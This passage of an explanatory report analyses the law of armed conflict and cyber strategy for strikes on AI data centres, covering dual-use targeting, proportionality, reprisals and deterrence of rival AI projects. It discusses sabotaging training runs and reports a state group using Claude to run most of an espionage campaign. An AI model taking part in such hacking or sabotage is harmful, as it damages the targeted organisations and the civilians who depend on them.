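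The military advantage need not be immediate, according to the US Defense Department's law of war manual, which Klonowska and Schmitt quote. Delaying a model that A's army expected to use in three months could therefore count, if the war was likely to last that long. The advantage of delaying a system that might appear in several years, or never, would probably be too speculative.

Fear of superintelligence affects how much doubt B may accept. If the value of the intended effect is one of the factors, B's lawyers could argue that preventing a decisive defeat justifies acting on weaker evidence. But the attacker in the earlier illustration of false alarms had a 16% chance of being right, and it could hardly call the site's military use almost certain, no matter what it feared.

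During a war between the United States and China, B might not need to make this argument. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a contract to provide cloud computing to the American armed forces, and Klonowska and Schmitt cite reports that Anthropic's Claude remained in use during the American campaign against Iran. If a frontier campus also ran models for the armed forces, its present use could make it a military objective. China could then attack it to disrupt those services, which would also set back the training run. A general war would remove much of the legal protection that frontier data centres have in peacetime.

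A peacetime missile strike on an AI project would have to pass this test as well as the UN Charter's. An army's command centre is a military objective even before fighting starts, but a company's research campus contributes to no military action at that point. B could justify the strike only by the campus's future purpose, so the strike could break both the laws of war and the Charter, even if it killed nobody.

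### Why the Amazon contract did not settle the matter

Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that any armed force used the Amazon data centres that Iran hit in the Gulf in March. They do not regard Amazon's contract with the Pentagon as enough to make them lawful targets, because the legal test applies to the building under attack rather than to its owner. Otherwise, one military customer would expose every Amazon data centre in the world to lawful attack, including those that serve only shops.

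They also doubt that the American armed forces kept sensitive data there. American rules generally require cloud contractors to store government data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official approves an exception. Running AI close to the fighting would be a more plausible use, since it reduces the delay in sending data. Other armed forces in the region might have used the sites too, but nobody has shown publicly that they did.

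Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards attacked the sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Klonowska and Schmitt reject this justification because an attacker must establish that a target is military before striking it. If commanders could attack in order to investigate, they could bomb any building whose use was unclear, which would nullify the duty to treat objects as civilian when their use is in doubt.

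Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran attacked because the United States or its partners might have been using the data centres. In that case, the legality of the strikes depends on what Iran knew and how much doubt remained. If the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to acquire one, the strikes were unlawful. They do not reach a final verdict, because Iran's intelligence and the sites' customers are not public.

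Moffet and Travers are less cautious and call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. They see no sign that the sites supported military AI or were going to. They add that even proof of military use might not have made the strikes lawful, because drones cannot pick out the military servers in a building that also serves civilians.

### The Russian and Ukrainian justifications

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examined four legal questions raised by the Russian and Ukrainian attacks. It appeared on 29 October, after Ukraine had struck the Yandex and Sberbank sites. According to the pro-Russian outlet ANNA News, the article found that Ukraine's strikes may have broken the law of armed conflict because Ukraine had not shown that the sites had military uses. The outlet's headline omits this uncertainty and says that Ukraine is breaking international law.

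The lack of public proof does not settle the matter, because a government may have intelligence that it cannot publish without exposing its source. The legal question is what the commander reasonably believed from the information available before the attack. But outsiders have no reason to accept an unsupported claim, whether from Kyiv or Moscow.

The military functions that Russia's defence ministry names, such as processing intelligence, could satisfy the test if its claims are true. According to Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026), the ministry said in September that the Bimobail and Parkovy data centres in Kyiv processed and transmitted information for the Ukrainian army. Rustem Klupov, a retired Russian colonel, told Sputnik that such strikes aim much more broadly to disrupt the infrastructure behind the state, the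 military and the economy, but only the military part of that aim fits the test.

Another Russian military commentator, Andrei Marochko, told the newspaper AiF, without giving figures, that most of the capacity of Ukraine's data centres supports the war. He called them lawful targets and mentioned AI used near the front. Even if he is right about the country's overall capacity, that would not justify attacking a particular data centre, which might handle only civilian business.

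Ukraine's aim of disrupting Russian military planning and communications would also be a valid reason to strike the Yandex sites, if the sites supported these activities. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of armed conflict, thinks a data centre may be a military objective if it stores military intelligence or powers military AI tools, according to Fakti's *Data Center Strikes*, a translation of a Politico report. But he says in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* that hosting bots or propaganda accounts would not be enough on its own. Zelensky's suggestion that the strikes had reduced bot activity therefore does not strengthen the legal case, even if he was right.

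### Sites that only sustain a war economy

A few months earlier, Ukraine's attacks on warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, raised the question of economic targets. Drones struck two warehouse complexes on 18 July 2026 and killed eight people. Zelensky said the warehouses supplied components for drones and navigation equipment. In a July article for Just Security, Schmitt wrote that if this was true, the warehouses were lawful dual-use targets. He rejects the common claims that any civilian use protects a building and that any link to the war, however remote, removes its protection.

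Zelensky also described the attacks as part of a campaign of "long-range sanctions". The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* argues that this description does not help justify them, because common ownership does not make a group of warehouses a military system. Each building needs a military function of its own. Similarly, evidence that one Yandex data centre served the Russian army would not justify bombing another that ran taxi bookings, unless the two worked together as part of a military network.

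Kyiv said it struck the warehouses to weaken companies that support Russia's war through taxes and goods its army can use, and to respond to Russian attacks on Ukrainian businesses. This account comes from *Украина перешла опасную черту*, a summary of a New York Times report published by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika.

Selling drone parts to the army contributes fairly directly to military action, but paying taxes does not. Nearly every profitable company pays taxes, so if tax revenue were enough, an attacker could bomb a shopping centre or a film studio. The ICRC and many governments therefore hold that, to be a lawful target, an object must contribute to military action itself and not just to the wider economy.

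The United States takes a broader view and accepts attacks on objects that help an enemy sustain a war. Its example is cotton in the American Civil War, which Union forces destroyed because the Confederacy exported it to pay for weapons. Even under this view, the link between the target and the enemy's ability to fight must be strong. Cotton was the Confederacy's main source of foreign income, whereas AI services are only one part of the American or Chinese economy.

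If that changed, the American view could put America's own data centres at greater risk. If a country earned much of its wartime income from AI, its largest campuses would resemble the Confederacy's cotton stores.

### Counting the harm at a mixed site

Suppose an army rents 2% of the servers in a data centre to run its targeting software, while hospitals, banks and shops use the other 98%. An attacker cannot destroy the army's servers without destroying the others. The site is a military objective, but lawyers disagree about which losses the attacker must weigh against the military advantage.

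The United States and Israel treat the whole building as one military objective, so they do not count damage to its civilian servers when judging whether an attack is proportionate, whereas the ICRC would. Klonowska and Schmitt describe both views for objects whose military and civilian parts an attacker cannot strike separately, and the table applies them to a data centre.

| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
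|---|---|---|
| **Civilians killed in or near the building** | Counts | Counts |
| **Damage to a civilian building next door** | Counts | Counts |
| **Patients who die because hospital systems fail** | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| **Civilian servers in the same building** | Does not count | Counts |
| **Civilian data on those servers** | Does not count | Counts only if data is an object |
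| **Shoppers who cannot pay online for a day** | Does not count | Does not count |

Under the American and Israeli view, the attacker would have almost nothing to weigh against the military advantage if it expected no deaths and no damage outside the building, even though 98% of the destroyed servers were civilian. Under the ICRC's view, the attacker would also have to consider less destructive options, such as using a cyber operation to cut off only the army's access, or hitting one part of the site if the military servers were in a separate area.

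The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* instead divides a data centre into three sets of components for lawyers to assess separately: the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. This division would help an attacker that could disable particular servers remotely. It is less useful to a drone operator, because a fire can spread from one server to the rest of the building.

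Moffet and Travers go further than the ICRC's approach to proportionality. They argue that attacking a mixed site with drones may be indiscriminate, meaning the attacker cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. They cite the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, it is unlawful to attack a mostly civilian data centre to damage its military servers if a more precise cyber weapon is available. In their view, an attacker without a precise weapon might have to leave the site alone.

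### Whether data is an object

Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual thought that data is not an object in the legal sense, because nobody can see or touch it. Others reply that people can suffer more from losing their medical or financial records than from losing the machines that held them. The treaties do not settle the question. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) points out that the Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, bans attacks on civilian objects without defining "object". The symposium adds that Russian hackers had used more than 15 kinds of wiper, malware that destroys data, during the war in Ukraine.

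Whether data counts as an object affects how lawyers judge the Amazon strikes. Some customers permanently lost data they had kept only in the damaged regions. If data is an object, the attacker had to count any foreseeable loss of civilian data. If not, the attacker had to count only the physical consequences of those losses, such as harm to a patient whose doctor could no longer see a medical record.

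An AI company's most valuable data is its models' weights. Suppose that B's hackers delete every copy of a civilian model's weights during a war, without damaging any equipment. If data counts as an object, the deletion is probably an unlawful attack on a civilian object. If it doesn't, the main targeting rules may not apply, and B could delete years of work that it would not be allowed to destroy by bombing. Treating data as an object would also make a military model's weights a possible military objective in their own right.

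A compromise would be to protect some kinds of data more than others. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* considers military data, essential civilian datasets and enemy propaganda separately. Hospital records would then have a stronger claim to protection than a propaganda archive. A half-trained AI model would be harder to classify.

### How far knock-on harm counts

An attacker must consider indirect deaths, injuries and physical damage that it can foresee. If bombing a data centre would shut down hospital systems and kill patients, those deaths count just as deaths from the explosion do. Klonowska and Schmitt say that inconvenience does not count, so an outage that kept people in Dubai from reaching their bank accounts would matter only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

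The law is unsettled between those extremes. A water company's computers might stop working while the pumps stay undamaged and engineers keep the water flowing by hand. Lawyers disagree about whether the computers' loss of function alone counts as harm.

Moffet and Travers would give such losses more weight because cities increasingly use software to run water, electricity and transport. They suggest some attacks could also break the rule against destroying things civilians need to survive, which traditionally covered food, livestock and water supplies. In Kuwait, which gets about 90% of its drinking water from desalination plants, a long failure in the software that controls them could be as dangerous as damage to the plants themselves.

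These effects are hard to foresee because cloud companies rarely reveal which customers use which building. This secrecy protects customers from hackers and spies, but it also makes it harder for a military planner to know that a strike would shut down a hospital. The planner must still make reasonable efforts to find out. A government could help by telling its enemy that a particular site supports hospitals, although a less scrupulous enemy might learn from this where an attack would hurt most.

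### Retaliation

Calling a strike retaliation, as both Ukraine and the Russian press did in October, does not make it lawful to attack a civilian data centre. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the treaty. According to an Associated Press report in the Star Tribune, the ICRC says that energy systems providing essential services to civilians are in principle also protected against reprisals.

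A reprisal in wartime is an otherwise unlawful act that a state uses to make its enemy obey the law, not to take revenge. The United States and Iran are not bound by the Protocol's ban on reprisals against civilian objects, and the United States disputes that customary international law forbids all such reprisals. Even where reprisals are allowed, they must be a last resort, be proportionate to the enemy's violation and stop once the enemy complies.

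An attack on a military objective does not need this excuse. If the Sasovo data centre was supporting Russian military communications, the strike was not unlawful merely because Ukraine wanted to hit back. Without that military use, Russia's attacks on Kyiv could not make the strike lawful.

Many people find this unfair to a country under attack. Kyiv Independent's *Is Wildberries a legitimate military target?* describes the argument for responding in kind, which is that Russia had long attacked civilian logistics, including at least nine strikes on the Ukrainian delivery company Nova Poshta between May and July 2026. Asked about the warehouse strikes in August, Ukraine's foreign ministry spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, said his country could not let Russia kill its people without "a fair response". Russia's attacks may explain Ukraine's decision, but the rules protect Russian civilians whatever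 their government has done.

The ban also limits deterrence once a war has begun. A state may warn its enemy that it will attack the data centres the enemy's army uses, but it may not threaten to destroy civilian ones to turn the public against the war. An article in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* discusses a similar idea from NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia. The commander of the air operation said he would have liked to cut off Belgrade's power and water on the first night, so that its leading citizens would question the war. The article says critics were right to condemn this on legal grounds. Iran's threat to cause an economic crisis by striking American-linked data centres has the same flaw, because public distress is not a military advantage.

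### The defender's duty to separate

The defending state also has duties. It must take feasible steps to protect the civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways to do this with data centres:

- The armed forces can use only data centres that serve no civilians. South Korea built one for its defence ministry, and North Korean hackers who attacked it did not disrupt civilian services.
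- If the armed forces need a commercial provider, they can keep their work in separate buildings. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modular data centres for this purpose.
- If separate buildings are impracticable, the armed forces can at least avoid sites that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

These steps are required only where feasible. Israel, for example, says that commercial clouds give its armed forces advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centres could not provide. As AI improves, more governments may say the same, since few armies could afford a frontier AI campus of their own. Moffet and Travers think the duty should be strict. They compare mixing military and civilian computing to putting a munitions factory in a residential area, and fear that civilians could become a "digital shield".

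If A neglects this duty, B must still obey the rules on proportionality and precautions. But civilians in A would be in more danger, because a site that A's army uses may be a lawful target and B might accept the American and Israeli view of civilian servers.

Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians in a war. Governments need to consider this danger in advance because they cannot move a gigawatt campus once fighting starts. The Stargate site, for example, is beside Al Dhafra Air Base, so an attack on the base could damage the data centre even if nobody aimed at it.

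MAIM's proponents give similar advice for a different reason. They want large AI data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Distance reduces the danger from explosions and fires, but it does not protect patients whose hospital records are on the destroyed servers. To protect them, a government would also have to follow the proponents' advice to separate threatening AI projects from ordinary services.

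A campus that followed all this advice would be easier to attack without disproportionate harm to civilians, but that would not make it a lawful target. If the campus stood in a desert, served no outside customers and trained a model with no military purpose, B would still have no right to bomb it. If A's army then moved its targeting software there because the site was remote and well guarded, B could lawfully attack the campus in a war, and the attack might also destroy the training run.

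## Cyberattacks: what states already tolerate, and whether they can deter

States routinely hack one another, and no two are known to have gone to war over it. A cyberattack on a rival's AI project might be only a small step beyond what governments already tolerate, depending on what the hackers do. They may spy, or seek hidden access to infrastructure so that their government could disrupt it later (positioning). They may also stop a service for a time (disruption) or damage machines or buildings (destruction).

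| Kind | Operation | Suspected attacker | Main public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Espionage** | SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia | American sanctions and the expulsion of ten diplomats |
| **Espionage** | Salt Typhoon, 2024 | China | American sanctions on a Chinese company |
| **Positioning** | Volt Typhoon, 2023 | China | Public warnings, and an FBI operation to remove malware |
| **Disruption** | NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | Sanctions, and American charges against six Russian officers |
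| **Disruption** | Viasat, February 2022 | Russia | Joint public blame by Western governments |
| **Disruption** | Albanian government services, July 2022 | Iran | Albania broke off diplomatic relations |
| **Disruption** | Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Russia | Poland blamed Russia |
| **Destruction** | Stuxnet, 2010 | The United States and Israel | No open retaliation, but later cyberattacks that American officials blamed on Iran |
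| **Destruction** | Khuzestan Steel, 2022 | Israel | No known military response |

The years are when each operation took place or became public. Governments may also have retaliated in secret, so their full responses could have been harsher than the public ones.

### Espionage and positioning

In the SolarWinds hack, Russian intelligence spied on nine American federal agencies and about 100 companies. The Salt Typhoon hackers broke into American telephone companies and collected call records. Washington took both cases seriously, but it also spies on Russia and China, so it has little interest in treating espionage as an attack. After China took the American government's personnel records in 2015, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said you had to salute the Chinese for it. The response to a state that copied an AI model would probably be similarly mild, unless the victim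 thought the model would decide the balance of power.

Governments worry more when hackers position themselves to disrupt a network later. American agencies said in February 2024 that the Volt Typhoon hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Because the targets had little value for spying, the agencies judged that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these networks in a crisis. China denied any involvement. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that, at a secret meeting the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If the report is right, China was using its access as a warning.

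The victim of a hack may be unable to tell whether the hackers are only spying or preparing an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how this could turn a crisis between the United States and China into a conflict. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes a similar danger for nuclear forces, in which a government mistakes espionage for the start of an attack on its deterrent. An AI developer that found foreign hackers in its network would also have to guess whether they were measuring its progress, copying its model or preparing sabotage. MAIM requires rivals to measure each other's progress in this way routinely, so developers would often have reason to fear sabotage.

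### Disruption and destruction

Russia's 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies was the first known cyberattack on a country's power grid. It cut off power to 225,000 customers for several hours, according to *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019). The NotPetya malware did far more economic harm. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, permanently erased data and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx each lost about $300 million. The United States waited eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya and more than three years to charge the officers it held responsible.

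The Viasat attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion. It also cut remote access to about 5,800 German wind turbines. Germany is a NATO member, but the alliance did not treat the damage as an armed attack. In late December 2025, hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The power and heating stayed on, which probably made it easier for Poland to respond calmly.

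Cyberattacks that cause physical destruction are rarer. Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the machines that Iran used to enrich uranium. In 2022, a group that many analysts link to Israel claimed a cyberattack on an Iranian steelworks and published a video of spilled molten metal and a fire. Iran did not respond to either attack with open force, but it expanded its hacking after Stuxnet, and American officials blamed it for cyberattacks on American banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco.

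The cyber conflict scholars Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases in which a state used physical force in response to hacking. The United States killed Islamic State hackers with drones in 2015, and Israel bombed a building used by Hamas hackers in 2019. Both states were already fighting these armed groups, which could do little more to retaliate. Borghard and Lonergan also cite a survey of cyber incidents between 2000 and 2014, which found that rival states usually responded only to minor incidents, and with similar severity.

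States sometimes use cyberattacks alongside force. President Trump suggested that American "expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Such a case shows that governments find cyberattacks useful in a military operation, but not how a victim would react to one in peacetime.

Spoiling an AI training run would be closest to the disruption cases, though the cost could be much higher. Colossus 2 is roughly estimated to cost $47 billion. If its equipment lasts five years, each idle month would waste nearly $800 million. A year's shutdown would cost its owner almost as much as NotPetya cost all its victims combined. No state is known to have done that much damage to a single company in another nuclear power.

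### Why victims react mildly

States tolerate cyberattacks largely because the attacks have rarely been linked to deaths. In 2019, Borghard and Lonergan wrote that no one had been reported to have died as a direct result of a cyberattack in more than 30 years. A London hospital trust has since said that a 2024 attack on a medical laboratory contributed to a patient's death, but the attackers were criminals demanding a ransom. Even a cyberattack that caused a long blackout might kill fewer people than a small bombing campaign. When Hurricane Sandy cut power to more than 8.5 million American customers in 2012, some for weeks, about 50 people died as a result of the outages.

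Most victims also recover. The South Korean banks and the film company Sony were soon working again after destructive attacks that the United States or South Korea blamed on North Korea. A government that expects a service to return has less reason to start a war over its loss.

Deniability gives the victim time. Investigators may need weeks to identify the attacker, and its government may not want to publish the intelligence that convinced it. Tempers can cool in the meantime, and a victim that prefers not to retaliate can avoid naming anyone.

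Leaders also fear that retaliation may escalate, sometimes before they have done anything. The Cato Institute repeats an anecdote from the journalist Bob Woodward, in which Trump complained to his homeland security adviser that cyber operations would get him into a war. The record suggests that this fear is exaggerated for small operations, but nobody has much experience of large ones.

Scholars disagree about which of these explanations matters most. Borghard and Lonergan emphasise the technical limits of cyberattacks, which take long preparation and have uncertain effects. An analysis in War on the Rocks also considers whether states keep their operations below a certain severity because they fear retaliation. A rival could sabotage an AI project fairly safely if cyberattacks are inherently too weak to start a war. But if states have avoided war by holding back from the most harmful attacks,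 a campaign strong enough to stop a leading AI project might exceed the limit that has prevented war.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. In calm periods, they can relieve pressure because they are temporary, covert and bloodless. They become more dangerous when states use them over issues that seem to threaten their survival, or when war already looks likely and a surprise cyberattack seems to offer an advantage. A bid for AI dominance would be an issue that seems to threaten survival. Most of the evidence that states tolerate cyberattacks comes from disputes with much lower stakes.

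### What surveys show about public support for retaliation

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans judge a cyberattack by its effects or by the means used. As they explain in Good Authority, they recruited nearly 1,100 American citizens through an online labour market. Each person read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States and chose which kinds of retaliation they would support. The attacks varied in method (hacking, air strikes or nuclear weapons) and in how severe their consequences were.

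When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliatory airstrikes was:

- 42% after a cyberattack;
- 55% after a conventional attack;
- 62% after a nuclear attack.

The means of attack therefore mattered even when the death toll was the same, though 42% is still a lot of support for bombing another country. The size of the gap is less certain. If participants were split evenly across three kinds of attack and at least two levels of harm, each group had at most about 180 people, so each percentage could be off by about seven points by chance. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may have trouble imagining a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may find hacking less frightening because they see no bombs.

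Economic damage can also make people want a harsh response. Leal and Musgrave (2023) asked Americans to respond to hypothetical cyberattacks that differed in several ways at once, including the attacker, the number of deaths and the cost. People generally favoured a response in kind, but accepted escalation as the harm grew. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), billions of dollars in damage drew the same retaliation as several deaths. An attack that ruined an AI campus could easily do that much damage without hurting anyone.

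Other experiments focus on whether people know who attacked. *Responding to uncertainty* argues that whether an attack is covert affects support for retaliation more than how it is carried out or how much damage it does, because the victim may be unsure who the attacker is or may find out only much later. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* tested 2,025 Americans and also found less support when the evidence was weaker, but they gave rivals less benefit of the doubt than allies. If an American training run failed, China could therefore expect ambiguity to protect it less than it would protect a friendly country.

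Public opinion was fairly restrained after the SolarWinds hack, a real case of espionage. In one poll, half of the women supported sanctions and only 13% supported a physical response, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*. Fewer than half of all respondents had seen much news about the hack, whereas an outage that closed banks would be more widely noticed.

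None of these surveys can show what a president would do. Leaders see secret intelligence, hear from generals and allies, and have to live with the consequences of their decision. They can also shape public opinion by how they describe an attack. Kreps and Schneider mention evidence from war games that American decision-makers are more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with force, which is consistent with the surveys. But the surveys covered only Americans, so they are little help in predicting how China's leaders would respond to American sabotage, or how much Chinese public opinion would influence them.

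### The secrecy problem

The features that make cyberattacks tolerable, such as their modest and temporary effects, also make them less useful as punishment. A victim that barely reacts to one attack may have little fear of the next. The secrecy of cyberattacks also makes deterrence harder.

If a state reveals exactly how it could break into a rival's data centre, the rival can fix the weakness, whereas a missile can be paraded or tested in public and rivals will still be unable to stop it. An article in War on the Rocks summarises the problem: "Cyber operations are secretive, but secrets cannot coerce." Using the capability also exposes it, which Borghard and Lonergan call its "use it and lose it" quality. General Paul Nakasone, who then led US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that such tools rarely lasted six months, whereas a guided bomb could last for years.

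In the earlier example, state A gave up its AI project only if it thought an attack was more than two thirds likely. Suppose state B knows of a hidden vulnerability in A's data centre that gives it an 80% chance of a successful attack. A doesn't know about it, thinks a successful attack is only 20% likely and carries on. If B proves that it has access, A fixes the vulnerability, the chance of a successful attack falls to 10%, and A still carries on. B can do real damage, but it can't use that ability to deter A.

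This example assumes that A can find and close the gap quickly. Healey (2023) thinks revealed capabilities stay useful for longer than scholars claim, because attackers continue to exploit known weaknesses for years. Many organisations are slow to fix their systems, but a frontier AI developer that had just received a threat from a foreign government would have much more reason to hurry.

### Continuous competition instead of threats

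The American strategists Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think governments should stop treating deterrence as the main purpose of cyber operations. Fischerkeller and Harknett first made this argument in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), and all three later developed it in the book *Cyber Persistence Theory*.

Deterrence works by keeping an opponent away, but *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2017) argues that connected networks keep states in constant contact, so a state that waits to punish an attack leaves the initiative to its opponent. The networks also change all the time, which creates new weaknesses as old ones close. The paper therefore recommends that a state seek security by continuously looking for weaknesses, fixing its own and exploiting its opponents', rather than by relying on their fear of punishment.

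In the slides *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, Fischerkeller (2023) describes the usual result as a series of faits accomplis, meaning gains that a state takes before its opponent can prevent them. They stay below both the use and the threat of force. Through this competition, states may gradually learn what the others will accept. The theory calls this "agreed competition", although nobody signs an agreement (Lonergan, 2022).

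Covert sabotage of an AI project would fit this theory well, but it would not be MAIM, because B would slow A's project whenever it could, without setting a red line, making a demand or promising to stop. A would have no reason to abandon the project, because doing so might not end the sabotage. A War on the Rocks review of the book praises its account of why states behave this way but finds its policy advice weaker.

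Borghard and Lonergan reach a similar conclusion about coercion on practical grounds. A hacking tool that works against one system may fail against another with slightly different software. The intelligence work can take up to 100 times the effort of the attack. Once an exchange begins, each side improves its defences, so the attacker has to find new ways in. A state may therefore be able to make one damaging attack but not the series that a threat of escalation requires.

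Retaliation also has a poor record as a deterrent. A study by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that cyberattacks neither provoke nor deter further attacks, according to The Washington Post. Sabotage under MAIM might therefore be less likely to cause a spiral of retaliation than critics fear, but also less likely to change the victim's behaviour than supporters hope.

According to another article in War on the Rocks, coercion often fails whatever tool a state uses. Economic sanctions and bombing campaigns have long records of failure, so cyber threats should not be dismissed just because they often fail too. According to the article on the secrecy problem, cyber operations may still contribute to coercion if they do increasing harm and unsettle the opponent's leaders. But B would have to keep up the pressure for a long time, which would be difficult against a developer that repaired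 its defences after each attack.

### Whether a reputation for access is enough

B might not need to reveal a particular weakness in A's systems to make its threat credible. If A believes that B's hackers can always find some way in, their reputation can be enough.

Suppose B has ten independent ways to sabotage A's project, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89%. If B reveals one to prove its skill and A blocks it, the other nine still give B an 87% chance. Revealing a method therefore weakens B much less when it has many others. In practice, the methods may not be independent, since a single precaution, such as disconnecting the training system from other networks, could block several of them.

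A also has to believe that B would use its access. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that it would, as in the earlier example, the overall chance of successful sabotage is about 61%, still below the two-thirds threshold. The Stimson Center (2025) likewise calls cyber deterrence in general "primarily a question of political resolve". Russia and China have long known that American intelligence is very good at hacking, but have continued to hack the United States.

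States have found ways to hint at their access without giving details. In 2019, The New York Times reported that the United States was placing code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. Volt Typhoon also served as a warning once American agencies made it public, whether or not China intended them to find it. The disclosure made Americans more aware of what China could do in a war over Taiwan, but it also led companies to look for the hackers and remove them.

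*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) uses a wargame to study successful threats, which are usually impossible to observe because the deterred attack never happens. In the game, Tantalus, players secretly choose an action, then receive any threats from other players and may change their choice before it takes effect. Researchers can therefore see which attacks a player would have carried out without the threat. The data come from 394 games with 1,090 players.

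In the game Booth and Reddie studied, threats of cyberattack were less effective than nuclear threats at making players change their plans. But threats of punishment worked about as well against players planning a cyberattack as against those planning a conventional one. Players rarely threatened to punish cyberattacks, apparently because they regarded such attacks as inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that governments are neglecting a useful tool, though they acknowledge that a game may not reflect how real officials behave.

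The results are a problem for MAIM, because the threat it relies on was the weaker of the two in the game. The state developing advanced AI could respond with the stronger kind, and Wildeford and Delaney describe this option for the United States. But the United States has seldom threatened severe punishment for other cyberattacks, and China might not take such a threat seriously if the United States had never carried one out.

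### Delaying an AI project without deterring it

Stuxnet is the best-known example of sabotage that delayed a project without persuading its owner to stop. The journalist David Sanger reported that Iranian engineers at first blamed faulty parts and their own mistakes. They had no reason to reconsider the programme because they didn't know anyone was attacking it. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as when the worm became public.

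An AI developer could also mistake sabotage for ordinary faults, which are common when training on thousands of chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced most of them to hardware. A developer that made this mistake would probably still improve its equipment and save its work more often, which would make later sabotage less effective.

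Mistaking an ordinary fault for sabotage is more dangerous than the opposite mistake. If only 1% of the interruptions at Meta had looked like sabotage, the company would have had about four false alarms in less than two months. If China had threatened American AI projects, Washington might take such a fault for the threatened attack and retaliate. China could deny involvement, but Washington would have little reason to believe it, since China would also deny a real attack.

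B could reduce the confusion by telling A which failures it had caused. That would make the sabotage work as a warning, but it would also show A where to look for the weakness and whom to punish. B could also claim responsibility for an ordinary fault to appear more capable, so A would need reliable evidence before it changed its policy, and B would be reluctant to provide any.

Sabotage may also deprive B of its best source of intelligence. Hackers can use the same access to spoil a training run and to watch its progress, and A may discover both the sabotage and the spying when it investigates the failure. Borghard and Lonergan note that governments weigh this loss whenever they consider an attack. The loss is particularly serious for MAIM, because B needs to see whether A has stopped or is starting again elsewhere. After sabotaging A's project, B might know less about it just as the danger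 of war was rising.

### How well AI developers could resist a state

Hendrycks and colleagues treat preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres as a well-defined technical task. They consider agreeing on thresholds and signalling intentions much harder. Borghard and Lonergan's account of how much preparation an attack needs suggests that the technical task could be hard too. Its difficulty depends largely on how well developers protect themselves.

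Evidence on how well AI companies are protected is incomplete, because they have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defined five levels of protection, the highest of which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought companies could not yet reach that level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. When Anthropic strengthened its protection in May 2025, it said the new standard was not meant to stop sophisticated states that specifically targeted the company.

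Insiders add to the risk. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. The case shows that a single employee could take valuable information from one of the world's most experienced technology companies. Ding took the files in 2022 and 2023, however, so the case doesn't show how good Google's security was by the time of the verdict.

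These examples concern theft. Sabotage may be easier, because a developer that protects its model's weights very well might still depend on outside companies for power, cooling and software. But it may also be harder, because a saboteur may have to keep disrupting the project for months, whereas a thief needs to succeed only once.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that MAIM would also need AI projects to be vulnerable to hacking by rival states but secure against criminals and terrorists. That is possible only while states are much better at hacking than everyone else.

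### How AI changes attack and defence

AI models have become much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, which could narrow the gap between states and other hackers. In July 2026, Booth and Reddie wrote that AI tools were making it even easier to start hacking. If criminals can use AI to do what only intelligence agencies could do before, developers will need stronger security against criminals, and that security will also obstruct states.

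In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to do 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. The figures are Anthropic's own, and some outside experts complained that it published too little evidence to check them.

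On the defensive side, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Both cases are better evidence of what each side can use AI for than of how well it works now, because models have improved considerably since.

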